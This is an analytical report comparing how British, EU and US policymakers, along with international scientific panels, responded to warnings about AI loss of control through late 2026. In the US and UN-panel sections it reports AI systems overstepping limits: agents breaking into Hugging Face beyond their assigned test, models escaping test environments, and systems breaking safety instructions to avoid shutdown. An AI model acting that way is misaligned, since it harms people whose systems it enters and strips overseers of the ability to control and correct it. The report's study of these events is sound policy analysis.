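Independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote the code after comments from nearly 1,000 participants and separate meetings with the companies. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern themselves. Two of the vice-chairs came from the circle that had advised the British government. Nitarshan Rajkumar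 had worked for the government on AI policy, and Markus Anderljung was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had helped write the paper on frontier models that Sunak's advisers saw in 2023.

Through his appointment, Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, therefore helped decide how companies must guard against the danger it named. This fits Haas's account, in which members of an epistemic community gain influence by taking such posts. His theory fits less well in another respect, since it suggests that governments would leave measures against loss of control until last, but the code included them alongside measures against weapons and cyberattacks. Bengio's appointment can't explain why legislators created the category of systemic risk, because they did so before he was appointed.

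Critics concerned about present harms also lost influence as the code was drafted. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but the final version omits it from the four that every signatory must assess. Companies have considerable freedom even on those four, because each proposes its own thresholds for acceptable risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could impose fines.

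### How far each government went

Officials in London and Brussels clearly noticed the warnings, but nobody can observe what they privately believed. That leaves three degrees of acceptance on which to compare Britain and the EU.

| Degree | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Public endorsement | Sunak in 2023, with reservations; Burnham in November 2026, with few | Von der Leyen in September 2023 |
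| Institutional adoption | An institute that has tested frontier models since 2023 | An AI Office, set up in 2024, to oversee the rules for general-purpose models |
| Binding action | No duty on developers to prevent loss of control; a clause on inspection and testing proposed in October 2026 | Duties for models with systemic risk since August 2025 |

Britain's prime ministers have said more about loss of control than the European Commission's president has, and Britain built the first state body to test for it, yet only the EU has imposed a legal duty on developers. Legislative timing explains this better than a difference in belief. When the warnings came, the EU had a bill halfway through its legislature, and negotiators needed only to add to it, whereas Sunak's government had just published a white paper opposing new laws. The term "systemic risk" was also broad enough that legislators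 who cared about disinformation or market power could vote for the same articles as those who feared extinction, so the AI Act is weak evidence that most of them accepted Hinton's argument.

European negotiators settled the rules within nine months of the pause letter, using an existing draft. Kingdon's theory, with the one-year limit set for it earlier, accounts for this timing. British ministers also used existing legislation, responding to the events of 2026 by amending a cyber-security bill already before Parliament. If the theory holds in Britain, the amendment should become law by July 2027, a year after the break-in at Hugging Face.

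## How the warnings were received in the United States

American policymakers heard the same warnings in 2023 as Sunak and von der Leyen, and within months President Biden had imposed a legal duty on AI developers. President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. In 2026 alarm in Washington was greater than it had been in 2023, although the president dismissed it. Acceptance rose, fell and rose again within four years, while the main experts and their arguments stayed much the same.

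### Hearings and an executive order

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an earlier statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have been warning about job losses. In July the subcommittee heard a fuller warning from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei told the senators that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks.

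Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, formed a bipartisan working group and invited technology executives to advise it. Its 2024 report recommended spending at least $32 billion to develop AI and safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Congress passed no law on frontier models.

President Biden acted without Congress, through an executive order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and to share their safety test results. The order listed evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities. This was binding action on loss of control, five weeks before European negotiators settled their own rules, but companies only had to report, and the next president could revoke the order alone. Biden's deputy chief of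 staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

### A veto, a new president and a second bill

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down completely and hire outside auditors. They could have faced lawsuits if they broke the rules and disaster followed. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. LeCun opposed it, and so did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress.

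The California legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, but objected that the bill sorted models by cost and size and might miss smaller ones put to dangerous uses. Because prominent scientists were on both sides, he could reject the bill without seeming to reject science. He then asked Li and other academics to advise him on what the state should do.

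Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and officials increasingly spoke of AI as a race. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In May Altman, who had also changed his position, told senators that requiring government approval before companies released models would be "disastrous". In June the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

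The change of administration explains this reversal more easily than weaker evidence does. Models had become more capable since 2023, and nobody had refuted the argument about loss of control. A sceptical official could fairly say that two years had passed without a catastrophe, but most of the warnings concerned systems that didn't exist yet. Jasanoff's theory of national cultures can't explain a reversal this fast.

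Not everyone in politics followed the president. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, which drew on the advice Newsom had commissioned. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incidents it covers include a model evading its developer's control.

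SB 53 contains neither the shutdown requirement nor the liability provisions of the bill Newsom vetoed, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Newsom had said in his veto message that he took the danger seriously, so his signing SB 53 the following year does not necessarily mean he had become more worried. The new bill demanded less of developers, and he had an expert panel to cite.

### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

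By the spring of 2026, the federal government had begun to act on AI again. On 27 April, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a package of more than 20 earlier AI proposals. In May, Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of its Mythos model finding software flaws, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

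The Trump administration had mocked talk of safety, but on 2 June Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Ten days later the administration issued its directive against two Anthropic models, which the company had to suspend for nearly three weeks.

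In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days later. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the break-in that brought the bill publicity began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. On that reading, the bill would not have covered the break-in.

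### The insiders' warning and the president's answer

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September. He wrote on X that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares after four months at the company, and that colleagues still there publicly agreed with him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Indian Express.

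Coxon had made a personal sacrifice to speak out, as Hinton had when he left Google. The colleagues who stayed took a different kind of risk, because Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that some investors thought could reach $2 trillion. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed within hours.

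Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. A week later, *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on safeguards.

Some Democrats were not persuaded. The ranking Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. Coxon had inside knowledge and no visible motive to exaggerate, but the lawmaker found him less credible because his claim was so extreme. Parliamentary staff presumably had similar legislators in mind when they told ControlAI that no MP would sign a text containing the word "extinction". Legislators can evidently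 favour institutional adoption of a warning they don't believe. The same lawmaker supported creating a select committee on AI because it could "do that work for me" and save staff time.

Hinton addressed senators on 16 September in the private briefing that Bernie Sanders had arranged. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed two other speakers in advance: Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the break-in. No AI company was on the programme. Hinton had the authority of a Nobel Prize, and Cotra could give evidence of what the agents had done. Because the meeting was closed, there is little record of which speakers persuaded anyone.

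Trump told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Johnson argued that the fear of extinction was overstated, that companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican Senator Thom Tillis disagreed, rejecting the word "hoax", but he too wanted industry to write the first rules.

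On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Two weeks earlier he had called the issue a hoax. He may have come to believe that some of the danger is real, or he may have wanted to make a law look unnecessary. The text is consistent with either motive. The accord also gave Johnson the self-policing he had asked for.

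A day after the signing, Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress at OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) cited the break-in as evidence that reasonable-looking scores on tests of a model's behaviour offer little assurance. He said the models involved had such scores, yet the agents knowingly went beyond their assigned task. He warned that more capable systems might do the same without anyone noticing in time. He guessed there was a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, and wanted companies to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from about half to perhaps a tenth.

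### The bills

By then Congress had more proposals than it had time to consider before the election. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) cites Senate aides as saying that negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

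In October Anthropic circulated a bill of its own. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a bill that would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report incidents. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer. The proposals differ most in who would have the power to stop a dangerous model.

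| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran, July) | Department of Homeland Security | After certain catastrophic incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, summer) | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | On finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | The government, with federal courts involved | Before release of certain models |
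| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar, September) | Congress, through the Act itself | At once for superintelligence; other advanced work pauses until a new agency exists |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| American AI Security Act (the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, November) | The National Security Agency, by reviewing models before release | Release would generally depend on following its recommendations |

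Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Four months earlier, the administration had made the company suspend two of its models without going to court, so Anthropic stood to benefit from that clause regardless of its views on catastrophic risk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so the draft is consistent with that position only if it is strong.

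The fastest bills fit Kingdon's account, in which politicians respond to a shock with proposals they already have. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. (The law firm Crowell & Moring dates the Act itself to June, but the House numbers bills in the order they arrive, and the Act's number comes after that of the Kill Switch Act of 23 July.) Hawley and Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearings together, had first introduced their bill for government tests of advanced AI, including tests for loss of control, in September 2025.

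Other proposals fit the events of 2026 more closely. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Maria Cantwell that would make developers report any loss of control over autonomous agents, and a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue. In November Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build better ones. This practice worried Coxon and Kokotajlo, but it had little to do with the break-in. Some legislators did learn from the year's events and warnings, although they took months to put what they learned into a bill.

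Haas's theory, which predicts that measures against loss of control come last, fits the evidence less well here, as it did in Europe. Anthropic's draft lists only three grounds for halting a model: escape from its developer's control, biological weapons, and cyberattacks.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI.

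The evidence for that mandate is an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans gave that answer. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

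Both figures can be right. Voters can rate many issues as major when a pollster asks about each one, while Buchanan's respondents seem to have chosen between AI and other issues on a list, including the cost of living. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, the warehouses of computers that run it. In *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, Nazzaro and Frazin treat the same result as a finding about data centres alone, and report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy worried voters more. Voters limited data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction would have given NBC the same answer, so the poll shows hardly anything about belief in catastrophic AI risk.

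Politicians may act on the mandate anyway. Wiener, who wrote California's bills, won a House seat and wants federal rules against catastrophic risk. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence. Gottheimer and Lawler announced their bill for mandatory reviews in September, although MeriTalk dates it to a week after the vote.

Twenty-six House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November. The caucus is a voluntary group that can brief colleagues and promote bills but can't pass them. Smalley (2026) noted in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of the members were Republicans. The founders named loss of control over advanced systems among their concerns. They said they founded the caucus because of the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's later admission that its own models had got out of test environments.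 They did not mention the election in that explanation. The caucus also plans to convene developers, officials and outside experts quickly when an AI system causes an incident. If it does, it will be working partly as a boundary organisation, though one that answers only to politicians.

### The position in early December

Democrats agreed that AI should be a priority but disagreed about who should handle it. Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for majority leader to set up a select committee, a temporary panel that could work across existing committees' boundaries. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argued for a select committee with members from both chambers. Senator Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee,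 wanted to see the details. Sanders, who will probably chair another committee, didn't immediately endorse the idea, although he is the Senate's best-known advocate of a ban on superintelligence. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, told the Associated Press that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense".

In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against such a panel to protect their own jurisdictions. The dispute may determine how fast Congress acts, though it has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer, who hadn't said whether he supported a panel, as their leader over Van Hollen. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, had declined in October to rule a panel out. The House will decide the matter in the rules it adopts in January, according to The National Law Review's *Congressional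 Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

Republicans still controlled both chambers until then. The same day, a subcommittee of the House Science Committee held a hearing titled "Innovation at Work: How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hoped to pass his version of the FRONTIER Act before the new Congress meets on 3 January and had not signed on to Trahan's changes, which would leave in force the stricter state laws that the original would have overridden. Lieu wanted the Kill Switch Act passed in the same few weeks.

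After January the president's veto becomes the main obstacle. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Seven House Republicans had joined the caucus. In November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Binding federal rules like those Hinton or Coxon would want therefore depend on Trump changing his mind or many Republicans defying him.

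California had meanwhile gone further. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Newsom's office announced that he had signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, supported it. The legislature must have passed the bill before Coxon said anything.

### What did the work in 2026

Four explanations have some support: the break-in, the insiders, the election and the groundwork of earlier years.

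| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The caucus cites the break-in as a reason for existing. | Congress was most agitated seven weeks later. The quickest bill would not have covered it. |
| The insiders | Dozens of members called for action within three days of Coxon's post. | Earlier resignations had much less effect. At least one senior Democrat thought less of Coxon for his prediction. |
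| The election | It changes who sets the agenda from January, and many Democrats think voters want action. | The alarm preceded the vote by eight weeks, and most voters cared more about other issues. |
| Groundwork | The main House bill came from a June draft. Anthropic's bill uses thresholds close to those in SB 53. | Earlier bills had waited for a year or more without a vote. |

The comparison with earlier insiders is the most useful evidence. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. That June, he and other current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter about the dangers, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed. Congress did not panic, so a warning from insiders was not enough by itself in 2024. By September 2026, the models were far more capable, agents had broken into a real company, and Coxon's former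 colleagues were openly agreeing with him while still employed. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

Congress was in recess for most of the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and Coxon's resignation, so the delay is weak evidence that the break-in had little effect until he spoke. Members who were alarmed in August had no votes to hold and fewer reporters asking them questions. They returned on 14 September, six days after Coxon's post and two days after Amodei's essay, with four days of House business left before the campaign. The congressional calendar alone was reason to expect statements about AI to cluster in that week, whatever had prompted them.

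The causes also reinforced one another. Coxon might have resigned even without the break-in, but fewer people would have believed him. The break-in might have passed for an ordinary hacking story if insiders hadn't explained its significance to politicians. Members who wanted to respond could put their names to a bill within days because Lieu, Obernolte and others had spent years writing them. When an outcome needs several causes, nobody can divide the credit between them, even with more precise dates.

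British ministers heard about the same break-in and the same resignation, and they also moved towards new powers over AI companies, though Britain held no general election that autumn. This kind of shift therefore doesn't require an election, but the comparison is limited because Britain had a new prime minister. A researcher could learn more by collecting every American legislator's statements on AI, week by week from the spring, and checking who spoke before the break-in, who began after it, and who began only after Coxon. Private diaries and staff emails would be better evidence, but they may take decades to become available.

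The election also gave power to a party that was already more worried about AI. Voters chose that party mainly because of prices and corruption, so if Congress passes strict AI rules in 2027, the price of petrol will be part of the reason.

### Rivalry with China

Johnson's main argument against new rules was that the United States would lose to China. Daniel Kalish had already proposed that such rivalry explains why AI safety researchers have achieved so little. In *Existential Risk* (2025), a government thesis at William & Mary, Kalish applies Haas's concept of an epistemic community to case studies of the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, and asks why an international coalition of researchers and advocates failed to win lasting influence in either country.

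He finds that the coalition had many of the attributes Haas describes, so he doesn't think lack of cohesion was its main problem. Governments sidelined it when its aims conflicted with their pursuit of power and technological dominance. In the United States, Biden's early openness gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed focus on strategic advantage. The Chinese state supported AI ethics principles and gave some of the experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

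Other research supports parts of this account. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by technical and policy leaders and found people in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces how a small group of Chinese scientists took up AI safety in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese researchers later signed the extinction statement and attended the Bletchley summit. This made the subject respectable in China, though it still ranked below economic growth. After Britain and the United States founded their safety institutes, well-connected Chinese experts built a counterpart that could work with them. Foreign recognition gave these experts standing in Beijing, so contact between the two countries helped China's safety community, although rivalry limited that contact.

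Rivalry with China can't alone explain why American acceptance rose and then fell, because it was present both times. Biden had already imposed sweeping limits on chip exports to China in October 2022, a year before his order on AI safety. The change of president fits the dates better, although the new administration may have drawn its reasons from the rivalry. Kalish's choice of cases makes this hard to settle, because both countries are great powers and he has no case where rivalry is absent. The European Union is less of a contender and went furthest in law, as he would predict. Britain isn't a contender either, yet by early December it had still not placed binding duties on developers.

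Events since 2024 support Kalish's view more in the White House than in Congress or the states. Trump responded to the warnings of September 2026 by saying that the country would be in a very bad position if it didn't "win AI", and that month his government urged the other G20 countries to keep regulation light. But California adopted two laws after the period Kalish studied, and Republicans such as Moran, Lawler and Hawley co-wrote bills that would restrain American companies. If rivalry were decisive, these Republicans should have been the last to do so, though they may still drop the bills as a vote approaches.

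Fear of China has also helped some safety measures gain support. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* observes that "safety" means different things to different groups, which lets them work together. Controls on advanced chips, for example, appeal both to people who want to stay ahead of China and to people who want fewer companies to have dangerous systems. The same article argues that talk of existential risk makes the rivalry worse, because no government wants its rival to be the first to get a technology powerful enough to end the world. If that is right, the experts' warnings produced some of the competition that Kalish blames for the warnings' failure.

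In November 2026, after new revelations about Nvidia's chip sales to China, members of both parties tried to attach export limits to the annual defence bill. One version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions, and so did Johnson, who had warned that Congress would lose the race if it hurried to regulate AI.

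## International scientific panels on AI

When Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in September 2023, she also asked for a global panel on AI like the United Nations panel on climate change. Two bodies now do that kind of work. About 100 experts write the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025. The UN General Assembly appointed a separate group of 40 people, which published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first group and co-chairs the second.

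A minister who can't decide whether Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun is right about AI risk can cite a scientific panel instead. How credible the panel is depends on who chose its members, who could change their draft, and how they handled their disagreements.

### How the climate panel settles on a text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, does no research of its own. Its authors assess what other scientists have published. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes most of the steps by which they reach a text that governments accept:

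1. *Nomination.* Governments and organisations put candidates forward. A bureau of experts picks the authors by expertise, and also tries to balance regions, sexes, institutions and disciplines.
2. *Drafting.* The authors work in three groups, on the physical science, on the effects of warming and on ways to limit it. They meet repeatedly and argue until they agree. They don't vote.
3. *Review.* Outside scientists comment on the drafts over several rounds, and so do governments.
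4. *Grading.* The authors use fixed terms to show how sure they are. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. If they can't agree, they can describe the rival interpretations, and dissenters can attach comments.
5. *Approval.* Government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They can reword it, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

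Producing an international scientific assessment takes years and many people. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) report in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that one recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 scientific papers.

Line-by-line approval commits governments to what a summary says. A government that has approved a sentence can hardly dispute it when treaty talks begin, and Bommasani cites research that credits the approved summary with a "perceived binding force". Governments also use the approval process to change the text. In 2014 delegates cut a summary's figures showing emissions by country income group, because the grouping might have affected who had to pay for what. The figures stayed in the full report, which few ministers read.

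### What makes a panel influential, and what it leaves out

In *Global Environmental Assessments*, Mitchell, Clark and colleagues (2006) asked why some environmental assessments affect policy when many others don't. They found that influence depends first on whether each audience sees the work as credible, salient and legitimate. They also found that influence comes less from the finished report than from the process of making it, in which officials learn the science and scientists learn what officials need, so a sound report tends to have little effect on officials who had no part in that process.

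It therefore matters who takes part. Few people from developing countries helped write the IPCC's first report, in 1990. Those countries wanted the UN General Assembly, where they had a majority, to oversee the climate treaty negotiations, and it did.

Seeking consensus can lead a scientific panel to understate extreme outcomes, because its members agree most easily on a central estimate. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the scientists had no agreed way to model it. The IPCC disclosed this in the text, but a reader who remembered only the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres as roughly the worst case. The next assessment, in 2013, gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) think climate scientists habitually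 understate their findings, a tendency they call erring on the side of "least drama", partly because their colleagues forgive understatement more readily than exaggeration.

Panels can overstate risks too. In 2007 the IPCC mistakenly claimed that Himalayan glaciers might vanish by 2035. Some reviewers had questioned this, but the authors didn't deal with their comments adequately. In the uproar that followed, the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chairman asked the world's science academies to examine the panel's procedures. Still, the usual complaint is that consensus plays down extreme outcomes, and Bommasani concedes that this complaint matters for AI because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

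### Two panels for AI

In 2023, Ho and colleagues considered an IPCC for AI, which they called the "Commission on Frontier AI". They thought the aim worthwhile but doubted that such a body could build a consensus, because researchers had done relatively little work on the risks of advanced AI. Climate scientists had a mature discipline that helped them resist political pressure. Broad representation would make a commission fairer but might leave it less able to reach scientific conclusions. They suggested that smaller, less formal panels might respond faster. Bengio was a co-author, as were employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

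The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which governments commissioned at Bletchley, is close to that lighter design. According to its abstract, thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but the experts writing it had full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations. They accept sources that haven't been peer reviewed, and judge for themselves whether each one is original, influential and open about its limits. This lets them use research that is only weeks old, but readers have to trust their judgement.

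The UN panel is the broader and more formal body. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for its 40 seats, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms. The members include specialists in farming, health and children's rights as well as machine learning. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

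| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UN, 1988 | Governments at Bletchley, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Who picks the experts | A bureau, from names that governments and organisations put forward | Bengio leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints |
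| Size | 234 authors for one recent volume | About 100 contributors | 40 members |
| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks in seven domains, military uses excluded |
| Outside review | Several rounds | Advisers comment on drafts | Wider consultation to follow the first report |
| Do governments approve the wording? | Yes, in the summary | No | No |
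| How it records disagreement | Graded terms, rival interpretations, dissenting comments | Describes the range of expert opinion | A general notice that members need not endorse every point |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its preliminary report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous". Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body, funded or otherwise supported the work.

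The two bodies overlap. Bengio and at least four other members of the UN panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. So did Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. The UN panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report for some of its main points, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. When both bodies give the same warning, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for officials than agreement between two independent bodies would be.

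Neither group can easily keep pace with AI. Bengio's team published two short updates in the autumn of 2025 because so much had changed since January. OpenAI made its disclosure about Hugging Face 20 days after the UN panel issued its report. The panel can also publish briefs on single topics. The topics it has announced include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control.

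### Loss of control in the two texts

The 2025 Safety Report treats loss of control as a hypothetical future scenario. It reports broad agreement that the systems of the time couldn't bring it about, but expert views on the next several years range from implausible to likely. The 2026 edition adds that systems show early signs of the relevant abilities, though not at a level that would make loss of control possible, and that opinion still varies widely.

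The range of views among contributors to the 2025 edition helps explain this wording. Hinton and Stuart Russell have both warned about loss of control, while Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The four would not have agreed on a single number, but they could all accept a description of how widely experts disagree. An official who reads that description learns that experts are divided but gets little help in deciding what to do.

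The UN panel is firmer, writing in its summary that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, and that evidence of disobedience is accumulating. It adds that some systems broke their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid a shutdown. The panel also writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act.

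It attaches no probability, date or graded term to any of this. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and it does so on economics, where it reports forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. It lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, energy use and biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, although it is one of the most disputed questions in the field. The panel included the extreme risk but left out the dispute over it, whereas the climate research suggests that a panel would play down such a risk.

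The panel's forty members may have agreed on the sentence about loss of control because they were in a hurry, or because the term is vague. The panel doesn't define it. It could mean an agent that ignores an instruction and deletes somebody's files, which LeCun would probably accept can happen, or it could mean systems that outsmart humanity. The evidence is also uneven. When a later chapter repeats that methods of control "remain underdeveloped", it cites only a 2015 paper from an institute known for its fear of AI catastrophe. That paper explains the problem clearly, but it is too old to show what methods exist in 2026.

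Individuals made stronger claims when speaking for themselves than the panel had made collectively. Bengio said at the launch that science could not guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to a Reuters report in The Standard, whereas the statement his colleagues had signed was about agents violating instructions. The Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported a warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres drew a policy recommendation from a text that is not supposed to prescribe policy, saying, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Gill called the findings "independently verified" in a United Nations announcement, but the panel's job is to synthesise existing studies, and it did not repeat their experiments.

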